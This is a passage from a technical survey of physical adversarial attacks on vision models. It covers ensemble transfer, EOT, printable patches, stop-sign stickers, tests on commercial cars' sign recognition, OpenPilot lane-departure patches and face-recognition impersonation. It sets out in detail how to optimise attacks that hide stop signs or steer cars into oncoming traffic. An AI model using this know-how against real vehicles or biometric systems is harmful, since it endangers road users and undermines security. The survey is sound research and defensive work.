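Only one of the four methods that Wang and colleagues cite for reconciling the surrogates' gradients beat the plain ensemble on average, by 67.1% to 66.8%. These results hardly support their conclusion that adaptive weights and other such methods beat equal weighting.

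Targeted attacks transfer less well. The plain ensemble attack produced the chosen class on fewer than 1% of pictures for every transformer tested. The best single-surrogate attack, which learns which transformations to apply, succeeded on 41.5% of pictures for ViT and 84.3% for Swin, but only 0.2% for the adversarially trained network.

Ensembles also work against object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a pattern on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested it on a third, SSD. They pasted the pattern over objects in photographs and measured mean average precision, a detection score that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. SSD scored 52.1% with a plain white square and 32.1% with the optimised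 pattern. It scored 37.5% with a pattern made by an earlier method on YOLOv5 alone. Adding SSD to the ensemble lowered its score only slightly further, to 30.7%, so in this case access to the target model would have helped the attacker little.

### Queries, copied models and public weights

If the target returns scores, an attacker can estimate its gradient without a surrogate. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and compares the losses:

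∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + heᵢ, y) − L(x − heᵢ, y)] / 2h

The vector eᵢ is 1 at entry i and 0 elsewhere. If the loss is 0.352 when the value is raised by 0.01 and 0.348 when it is lowered by 0.01, the derivative is about 0.2. One full gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 536,406 for a 299 by 299 colour photograph. To save queries, the attacker can change every value at once along a random direction u, multiply the measured slope by u, and average over many directions. Fewer directions give a noisier estimate.

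Square Attack and Sparse-RS, described earlier, also use scores but don't estimate the gradient. If the target returns only a label, small changes to the image usually don't affect it, so the attacker has to search near the boundary between two labels. None of these methods work on a passing car that gives the attacker no output, unless they own a similar car to practise on.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two cases in which an attacker can sometimes get the weights. The target may come from a known open-source implementation, or the attacker may get hold of the detector and reverse-engineer it. The second risk mainly concerns models that run inside a phone, camera or car, because the device has to store the weights, whereas a model on a company's server sends out only its answers. Du and colleagues trained their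 own target instead of extracting a commercial model. They started from a YOLOv3 detector that others had trained on MS-COCO, a public collection of photographs.

Many developers start with a model whose weights are public and train it further. This changes the weights, so the public version is only a surrogate for the final model, though probably a good one. If a product uses the public weights unchanged, the attacker has white-box access. An attacker can also copy a model's behaviour by sending it pictures and training a new network on its outputs. The copy has different weights, so attacks developed on it work only if they transfer to the original model.

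### What happens to a faint pattern outside the file

A perturbation of 8/255 works because thousands of tiny changes each line up with the gradient. Turning the object slightly moves those changes onto different pixels, where they may have no effect or the opposite effect. Changes in light rescale them, and camera noise can be as large as the perturbation itself. *AdvScene* (2026) also points out that a printed pattern is fixed once placed, so it has to work in every view the camera gets.

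Distance removes fine detail from a printed pattern. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) considers a 2-metre decal with 256 dots along each side, photographed from above by a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres. About seven dots fit across one pixel, so each pixel averages around 50 dots. If each dot were randomly 8 levels brighter or darker, the average would typically change by about 1 level.

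Printing also changes the colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale of visible colour difference. For comparison, changing mid-grey by 8 levels produces a difference of about 3. The printed colours were about 46% less saturated than the requested ones.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that some still fooled a classifier. But Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, point out that the phone faced the page almost squarely, and that printed markers let Kurakin's team straighten and crop each photo. Ordinary adversarial examples usually failed when photographed from varying angles.

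### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues' answer was expectation over transformation (EOT), which researchers later used against defences that change the input at random. The attacker chooses a distribution of views r, covering such things as angle, distance and lighting, and optimises the average result:

maximise E[log P(t | r(x′))] subject to E[d(r(x′), r(x))] < ε and x′ ∈ [0,1]^d

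P(t | r(x′)) is the probability the network gives the target class t for one view of the altered object, E is the average over views, and d measures how different the altered and original objects look in the same view.

For a small example, take two colour values on an object and three views. The derivatives of the target's log-probability are:

| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 5 | 1 |
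| View 2 | −4 | 2 |
| View 3 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Average | −0.67 | 1.5 |

An attack on view 1 alone raises both values. With a step of 0.01, the log-probability rises by 0.06 in that view but falls by 0.02 in view 2 and 0.015 in view 3. EOT follows the gradient of the average log-probability over all three views, so it lowers the first value and raises the second. The log-probability then falls by 0.04 in view 1 but rises by 0.06 in view 2 and 0.045 in view 3, and the average gain is 0.022 instead of 0.008.

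For a solid object, the attacker optimises the texture, the colour pattern on its surface. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so the attacker can backpropagate the gradient to the texture. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at each step, at least eight of them new. For printed objects, they also varied colour error and camera noise.

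Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to make Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different sides, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and was right twice. In 100 photographs of a baseball designed to be labeled an espresso, the classifier gave that label 59 times and was right 10 times. Without the perturbation, it identified both objects correctly every time.

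These were white-box attacks on two objects, and Athalye and colleagues chose the viewpoints by hand. The simulated views allowed any rotation, but the greatest camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. They found that covering a wider range generally takes a larger perturbation, and some of their perturbations were noticeable.

Adding more kinds of variation doesn't always help either. Du and colleagues simulated rain, snow and fog while optimising patterns to hide cars from an overhead detector. The patterns became less effective, even on test pictures with simulated weather. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital test and reached the same conclusion from the detector's confidence scores. But the simulated weather helped when they measured average precision, which for a pattern on the roof was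 5.98% without weather training and 4.10% with it.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Two common penalties steer the search towards patterns that a printer can reproduce and a camera can see. The non-printability score adds up the distance from each pixel's colour p to the nearest colour c in a set C of printable ones:

NPS = Σ min ‖p − c‖₂, with the minimum over c in C

If a pixel is pure red, (1, 0, 0), and the nearest printable red is (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), it adds 0.35.

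Total variation penalises rough patterns. For each pixel and colour channel, it compares the value with the neighbours below and to the right:

TV = Σ √((p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})²)

A 4 by 4 square that is black on the left half and white on the right scores 4 in one channel. A checkerboard of the same size scores 18.7, and a distant camera would record it as plain grey.

Woo and Lee found that moderate smoothing strengthened a digital attack, although a penalty normally weakens one by restricting the search. Their patterns lowered the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains an object, by an average of 33% without the smoothness penalty, 81% with a weight of 1 and 47% with a weight of 40. Zhu and colleagues also saw a digital benefit on two of their three detectors. This is probably because the software shrinks the pattern when it pastes it into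 a picture, which blurs fine detail much as distance does. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), which displays its patterns on a phone screen near the face, drops the penalty because smoothness matters less there.

The standard colour penalty uses a generic list of printable colours, although printers differ. *TRAP* (2026) instead photographs a printed colour chart and trains a small network to predict how each digital colour will look to the camera. Shrestha and colleagues restricted the search itself to printed colours they had measured. Across repeated runs, this restriction made digital attacks stronger on three of six networks that label each pixel from a fixed list of classes, but weaker on two of four object detectors.

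### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the perturbation. Their attack replaces one region of the picture with a pattern that can have any colours, and leaves the rest alone. It applies EOT to the background as well as the view:

maximise E[log P(t | A(p, x, l, r))]

The function A applies a transformation r, such as rotation or resizing, to the patch p, then places it in picture x at location l. The average is over pictures, locations and transformations, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance.

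A perturbation that works on many pictures is called universal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found universal perturbations that change every pixel slightly. An attacker needs access to the whole image to apply these, whereas a patch only has to be somewhere in the scene. The full-image perturbations also did not reliably survive changes of view in Athalye and colleagues' preliminary tests.

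In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch came from a white-box attack on five networks, including VGG-16. In digital tests, patches made on four networks also worked on a fifth, but had to be larger. On a phone app whose model the researchers did not have, a printed patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. This may be partly because they had not used a printability penalty.

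Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must give the whole picture one label, which the most striking object determines. They expected an object detector to label the patch as a toaster and handle the rest of the scene normally. But a patch optimised against a detector can also affect how well it detects other objects. Du and colleagues lowered a detector's confidence in a car by laying printed strips on the ground around the car.

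### How a patch differs from an L0 attack

A patch is also sparse: it replaces some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. The tests on the sTRADES network showed that confining the changed pixels to patches can make a successful attack easier to find, even though an L0 attack could in principle change the same pixels.

Published attacks alter very different shares of a picture because their tasks differ. The one-pixel attack changes 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture, but the pixel is chosen for that picture and any wrong label counts as success, whereas a universal patch has to produce one chosen label across many pictures and positions. Even a small patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 picture, while the usual L0 budget of 50 pixels covers 0.1%.

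Changes to scattered pixels are nearly impossible to reproduce outside an image file. One might fall on the road, another on a tree and a third in the sky, and all of them would have to move whenever the camera did. A patch can be a single sticker that stays on its object. Its visibility may not matter much, since Brown and colleagues argue that people may take it for art and that many models run without a person checking every input.

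### From digital to physical success

Du and colleagues printed patches for real cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony and a drone. One design covered part of the roof and the other surrounded the car with strips. The table shows how far each lowered the car's objectness score. Physical results are ranges over different cars and conditions:

| Scene and patch | Random pattern, digital | Optimised, digital | Optimised, printed |
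|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Side street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

The strips lost the most effectiveness, while the roof patch showed no clear loss on the side street. Woo and Lee got similar reductions in digital tests in 2026, 73% for the roof patch and 86% for the strips. After comparing these with Du and colleagues' physical results, they suggest that strips depend on exact alignment with the car and its surroundings, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

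The digital and physical columns are measured slightly differently. The digital test compares the same picture with and without the patch, while the physical test compares average scores from separate films. Du and colleagues also did not film any cars with a random printed pattern, so part of the physical effect may come from simply covering the roof. A lower score doesn't always hide a car, since a score of 0.9 that falls by 25% is still about 0.68, above the usual detection threshold of 0.5.

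Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals on die-cast model cars, photographed from proportionally shorter distances. None of the attacks succeeded. With so few trials, however, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, and the simulated rate was only 12.1%. The result could therefore mean that the attack fails completely in the physical world, or only that it was already weak in simulation.

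## Attacks on traffic-sign recognition and self-driving systems

A wrong label matters on the road only if it changes how a car moves, and several programs run between labelling and braking. A camera takes around 20 pictures a second. An object detector labels the objects in each picture, a tracker matches them from one picture to the next, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. In many cars on sale, the software only recognises signs and displays them, and the driver decides how to respond.

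### From a missed frame to a missed stop

The tracker smooths over brief errors. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares the settings of several trackers. The tracker in Apollo, a complete driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row.

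Suppose stickers hide a stop sign in 70% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that the sign goes undetected in all of six given frames in a row is then 12% (0.7⁶). Another tracker, from a research paper, waits for 40 misses in a row, and the chance of that is below one in a million. If the stickers hide the sign in 98% of frames, the two chances rise to 89% and 45%.

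A hiding attack has to work at long range, before the car would begin to brake. A car at speed v that brakes at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 35 mph, that is about 20 metres with hard braking (6 m/s²) and about 36 metres with gentler braking (3.4 m/s²). A car that first detects a stop sign from any closer will overrun the stop line. An appearing attack, which makes the system report a sign that isn't there, only has to last until the tracker accepts the false sign. In Apollo that takes four frames, or a fifth of a second.

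### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack on a road sign stops well short of the tracker. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for one pattern that would make a classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from many positions. Their method, RP₂ (Robust Physical Perturbations), solves

minimise λ‖M·δ‖_p + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t)]

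The mask M is 1 where the pattern may go and 0 elsewhere, so the background stays as it is. The first term keeps the change small, and the second, the non-printability score, favours colours that a printer can reproduce. The last term is the average loss J for the target label t over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each picture. This is expectation over transformation, except that many of the views are real photographs, taken from various distances and angles in different light, because simulated views may leave out physical effects.

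Eykholt and colleagues had the weights, since they had trained both target classifiers themselves. LISA-CNN recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN recognised German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, with 95.7% accuracy. These are the shares of pictures that received the chosen speed-limit label:

| Pattern | Classifier | Photographs from fixed positions | Frames from a moving car |
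|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The researchers photographed the signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove at up to 20 mph and used every tenth frame. The classifier labelled an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame. Some attacks succeeded by only a small margin. From 5 feet away and well to one side, LISA-CNN classified the stop sign with abstract stickers as a speed limit sign with 37% confidence, compared with 31% for "stop".

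The researchers used the moving car only to carry the phone that filmed the sign. They later cropped each frame to the sign by hand and gave it to a classifier that could only output a type of sign. When they instead cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in the picture, LISA-CNN output the attackers' target label 70% of the time and GTSRB-CNN did so 60% of the time. Counting any wrong label, the rates were 90% for LISA-CNN and 100% for GTSRB-CNN.

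### The dispute over distance and angle

In the same month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that such attacks would fail against a moving car. A pattern might work from one distance, they said, but the car passes through many, and a majority vote over the frames would give the right answer. They attacked the YOLO detector, printed the altered stop signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from two distances. These are the shares of photographs in which YOLO still found a stop sign:

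| Printed sign | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The stronger attacks roughly halved detection at half a metre and had no effect at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign. They drove a Lincoln MKZ towards it with a webcam on the windscreen and YOLO running on a computer in the car. In one run the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames. Otherwise it handled the altered signs much as it did the unaltered prints.

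These attacks were easy to defeat because each one was optimised for a single photograph, not a range of views. At 1.5 metres, YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs, so an attack could cause few additional misses. Distance didn't always weaken the attacks, however. Fast-gradient-sign patterns made on a traffic-sign classifier reduced detection from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Those patterns were coarser, so more of them survived at a distance.

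A second paper from the same group tested the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues directly. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) ran YOLO and a slower, more accurate detector, Faster R-CNN, on the original pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues attribute the stickers' earlier success to hand cropping, which gave every sign the same size and position. A real detector never draws its box exactly around the sign, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN also worked on pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had fewer pixels to change.

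Lu and colleagues fairly criticised the claim that stickers could fool a car, but their evidence says little about detectors in general, because nobody had optimised those stickers against a detector. They claimed only that no one had yet produced an example that fooled one. Two months later, three of them published such examples in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their patterns fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, some of them as physical objects, but the perturbations had to be large.

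The reply from the other side came in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to suppress it in all 1,805 boxes. The new version of RP₂ lowers the highest stop-sign probability among them. It also places and rotates the sign at random during the search, and penalises rough patterns, which extended its range. These are the shares of video frames without a detected stop sign, filmed from 30 feet inwards:

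| Detector and place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The attack on YOLO was white-box, and the Faster R-CNN figures measure how well that attack transferred to a second model. In a preliminary test of an attack meant to make the detector see objects that aren't there, YOLO detected stop signs where there were only stickers on a wall and a cupboard, in 25% to 79% of frames depending on the video.

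So Lu and colleagues were wrong to expect changes of distance and angle to protect detectors, though they were right that success against a classifier is weak evidence of success against a detector. Their point about majority votes remained unresolved. Eykholt and colleagues said that a real system would not act on only a few frames, and they left the effect on a complete driving system for others to study.

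### Why the simulated car still stopped

Wang, Luo and colleagues took up that question five years later. They printed full-size stop signs with the strongest published attacks on four detectors and filmed them from the position of a car in its lane, from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often the detector missed the sign on each stretch of road. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers, and deleted its stop-sign detections at the measured rates.

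The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames. None of them made the car cross the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The 71% is for RP₂ on YOLO v2, and it overstates the attack's effect because YOLO v2 never detected even an unaltered sign from beyond 20 metres, and the score counts all those misses as successes. An unaltered stop sign would score 66% by the same count. Between 5 and 10 metres, where the detector always found the unaltered sign, the stickers hid it in only 10% of frames. Yet when Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated the original outdoor test, their copy of the attack hid the sign in 61% of frames, close to the published 63.5%. They say that earlier researchers had moved the camera straight towards the sign, whereas a car drives past a sign at the side of the road.

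Other attacks failed because of their timing. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) presents both hiding and appearing attacks. Its hiding attack worked well against YOLO v3 from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so the tracker was already following the sign by the time the car had to brake.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed attacks that take the whole car into account. Their first change was to sample each sign size during the search in proportion to how often a moving car's camera would see it. A sign of width L at distance D is s = fL/D wide in the picture, where f is the camera's focal length. At a constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is close to size s is proportional to 1/s², so a sign 30 pixels wide gets four times as many frames as one 60 pixels wide. Earlier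 attacks sampled all sizes equally and so gave too much weight to close views. The second change was to restrict the search to the distances that matter, from the stopping distance out to the furthest point at which the detector can find an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Frames hidden at the distances that matter | Runs in which the car crossed the line |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2 | 33.1% → 84.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 100% |
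| FTE, YOLO v3 | 33.8% → 65.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 40%; 30 mph: 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 26.6% → 57.4% | 25 mph: 0% → 10%; 30 mph: 0% → 80%; 35 mph: 0% → 100% |

FTE is an attack from 2022. The 10% figure also required an extra smoothness penalty. Faster cars were easier to fool because they have to start braking further from the sign, where it looks small and the attack is strongest. On average, either change alone raised the violation rate by 20 to 28 percentage points, compared with about 70 for both together.

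The original attacks' failure to make the car cross the line also depends on the car's settings. When the simulated car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6, the original FTE attack made it cross the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. The simulation may also underestimate the attacks, because it deletes detections independently from frame to frame. Real frames taken a twentieth of a second apart look almost alike, so real misses are probably often consecutive, and consecutive misses make a tracker drop an object.

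The same approach worked with pedestrians. A T-shirt with an adversarial pattern led to a simulated collision in 47% of runs before the redesign and 82% after it. All these patterns were printed or filmed in the real world, but the attacker knew the detector's weights and the car was simulated.

### Tests on commercial cars

The car-electronics company Harman was the first to report a successful attack on a production car's sign-recognition system. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drove a car past printed speed-limit signs on a test track in Israel. The attack was black-box, meaning they could read the speed limit the car reported but knew nothing about the model that produced it.

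The researchers generated the signs using their own classifiers, then screened about 1,500 candidates by showing them on a television, photographing the screen from many positions and running a different classifier on the photographs. About 100 candidates fooled that classifier in more than 90% of the usable views, and the researchers picked the final set from these by hand. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap, at speeds between 30 and 70 km/h.

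The 40% is therefore a share of carefully chosen signs, not of attempts. Before the screening, Morgulis and colleagues expected fewer than 5% to transfer. Their definition of success is also unusual. It includes signs that froze the recognition system for about a minute and excludes signs that the system ignored, which would count as successes in a hiding attack.

Results from one car reveal little about cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from best-selling brands, but did not disclose which results came from which model. They used the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between detectors in physical tests: RP₂, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three, partly with advice from the original researchers.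 They generated each attack using two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and targeted stop signs or 25 mph speed-limit signs, depending on what each car could recognise. This gave 30 combinations, and they drove past each sign three times.

| Car and sign | Stores a detected sign | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
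| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations, RP₂ made on Faster R-CNN and the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* made on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three drives. The other 28 failed on all three drives, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. FTE failed in every test, although its creators had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

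The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%, nearly eight times higher. The rates were 18.9% for RP₂, 46.1% for the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* and 89.8% for FTE. In the tests on cars, however, FTE never worked, while RP₂ succeeded completely in one setup. Transfer between research detectors therefore seems to be a poor guide to which attack will work on which car.

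Wang, Xie and colleagues also made only three drives per combination. At 95% confidence, three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The real share could be much lower, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands, including one they didn't test, and assumes that every model of a brand behaves like the one they drove.

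### Cars that store a detected sign

To find out why the attacks failed so often, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. These cars' software stores a detected sign and its position, and deletes the sign only after the car passes that position. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

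This design makes hiding harder, because a single stretch of successful detection is enough to store the sign. It makes appearing attacks easier for the same reason. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. Then

chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

chance of making one appear = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

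Suppose a sign is in view for three seconds and the car needs one second to store it. A hiding attack must work in all three one-second stretches to hide the sign until the car has passed. If it works 90%, 90% and 50% of the time in those stretches, its average success rate is 77%, but its chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%. An appearing attack can plant a false sign by working in any one stretch. If it works 10%, 10% and 50% of the time, its average is 23%, but its chance of planting the sign is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 60%. With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, the chances are 3% for hiding and 97% for appearing.

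Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated the results of published attacks in this way, using new outdoor measurements. Because they couldn't tell exactly how quickly a car stores a sign, they averaged over times from a twentieth of a second to one second.

| Hiding attack | Average over distances | Allowing for stored signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
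| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, transferred to six other detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

RP₂ does worse here as a white-box attack than after transfer (14.5%), which looks odd. The product depends heavily on the weakest distance range, and RP₂ almost fails between 5 and 10 metres against the model it was designed to attack.

The appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* has corrected figures of 87.6% white-box and 64.2% after transfer, although its white-box average over distances was only about a third of the hiding attack's. The correction also changes which improvements matter. One of the paper's designs nests a short-range pattern inside a long-range one. Adding it to an RP₂ appearing attack raised the average over distances by 22 points, but raised the chance of planting a false sign only from 98.2% to 100%.

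Stored signs can't fully explain the 28 failures, because no attack worked on Car 1, which doesn't store signs, and the only car the attacks fooled was Car 2, which does. Most of the patterns probably didn't transfer to the cars' detectors. The ease of appearing attacks was also calculated from research detectors, since the test on the four cars covered only hiding attacks.

The result also depends on speed. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, and at that speed a car takes 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. At 25 mph it takes less than 3. If an attack succeeds in 90% of one-second stretches, the formula gives it a 24% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and a 75% chance at 25 mph. Some of the attacks that failed in the car park might therefore do better on a road.

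### Pushing a car out of its lane

A lane-keeping system re-estimates the lane's position in every frame and steers accordingly, so small errors can add up.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* describes tests from 2019 on a real Tesla. The researchers had broken into the car's driving computer, so they could feed it pictures and read the outputs of its networks, but they treated the networks as a black box. They began with the network that uses camera pictures to decide whether to turn on the windscreen wipers. A search without gradients found a barely noticeable change to a dry-weather picture that raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82. A pattern on a television screen in front of the car started the wipers.

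Lane markings were harder to hide. Patches around a painted line removed it from the car's display, but the patches were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The lab concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust to attempts to hide lines, perhaps because the training pictures included many broken or partly covered lines.

Adding a lane was easier. At an intersection, a few small stickers on the ground made the car follow a lane that wasn't there and steer towards the oncoming lane. In MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*, a Tesla spokesperson calls the attack unrealistic. The stickers were also on a part of the road without lane lines, where lane keeping is not designed to work.

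In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) set out to attack lane keeping on roads with ordinary markings. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source system that drivers use in real cars. Its network finds the lane lines, and the rest of the software computes a path between them and a steering angle to follow it. The attack was white-box, but Sato and colleagues argue that someone could reverse-engineer closed systems too, by buying or renting the victim's model of car.

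One attack uses a patch designed to look like a dirty road repair. The patch uses only shades of grey, is darker than the lane lines and leaves those lines in place, so that a driver would see nothing wrong with the lane.

Fooling the network in one frame barely moves the car. The software limits how fast the steering can turn, so at 45 mph the car can move at most 0.3 millimetres sideways before the next frame. It has to move 73.5 centimetres to leave a motorway lane. The patch therefore has to work in many consecutive frames, and each frame depends on the ones before it because the camera's view of the road changes as the car drifts. Sato and colleagues calculated the drift with a simple model of the car's motion and warped their recorded images to match.

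The steering calculation has no useful derivative with respect to the picture, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth function that measures how far the detected lane bends to one side. They then followed that function's gradient.

They tested the patch in 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives. An attack counted as a success only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. At least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, taking 0.9 seconds on average, so a driver who noticed the first movement would usually react too late. In a separate driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

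Sato and colleagues also ran ten trials with a real car, which hit dummy obstacles every time, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. They injected traces of the attack into the car instead of laying a patch on the road. The trials therefore measured what a car does once its lane detection has failed, not how often a printed patch on real asphalt would cause that failure.

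## Attacks on face recognition

A face recognition network outputs a vector called an embedding, often with 512 entries. It can't choose from a fixed list of labels, as a traffic-sign classifier does, because most of the people it has to recognise enrol after training ends. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. To enrol someone new, the system only has to store the embedding of a reference photograph.

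### From a face to a match

Write e(x) for the embedding of picture x. The system compares two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

s(a, b) = e(a)·e(b) / (‖e(a)‖₂ ‖e(b)‖₂)

This cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and the system declares a match if it exceeds a threshold τ. In verification, such as unlocking a phone, the system compares the picture only with the person the user claims to be. In identification, it compares the picture with everyone enrolled and returns the closest match above the threshold.

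The attacker's two goals are then:

dodging: s(x + δ, own reference) ≤ τ

impersonation: s(x + δ, target's reference) > τ

The similarity takes the place of the loss, and the attacker follows its input gradient down to dodge or up to impersonate.

Suppose Alice's reference photograph has the embedding (1, 0, 0), Bob's has (0, 1, 0), and the threshold is 0.4. A new photograph of Alice gives (0.8, 0, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.8 with her own reference and 0 with Bob's. If a pattern on her face moves the embedding to (0.28, 0, 0.96), her similarity with her own reference falls to 0.28 and she has dodged recognition. If it moves the embedding to (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), her similarity with Bob's reference rises to 0.48, which is enough to unlock Bob's phone. But her similarity with her own reference is still 0.6, so a system that searched everyone enrolled would return "Alice".

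The threshold depends on how many strangers the operator will let through. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) cites a test of ArcFace, a widely used public network, in which the threshold is 0.328 if the system may accept 10% of strangers and 0.823 if it may accept only 0.1%. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

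### Why impersonation is harder

To dodge, an attacker can move the embedding almost anywhere that is far from the reference. To impersonate, they have to move it into a small region around one other person's embedding. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction has a similarity with any fixed embedding that averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.044. A threshold of 0.4 is nine standard deviations away. A pattern that simply scrambles the embedding will therefore dodge almost every time and almost never impersonate a chosen person. (Real embeddings aren't spread evenly, so chance matches are more common than this suggests.)

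Repeated attempts favor impersonation over dodging. Impersonation, like making a road sign appear, has to succeed only once, while dodging, like hiding a sign, has to succeed for as long as the person is on camera. A pattern that prevents recognition in 65% of frames has only about a 1% chance of working in all of ten independent frames. Phones reduce the impersonator's advantage by limiting the number of tries.

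### The other stages

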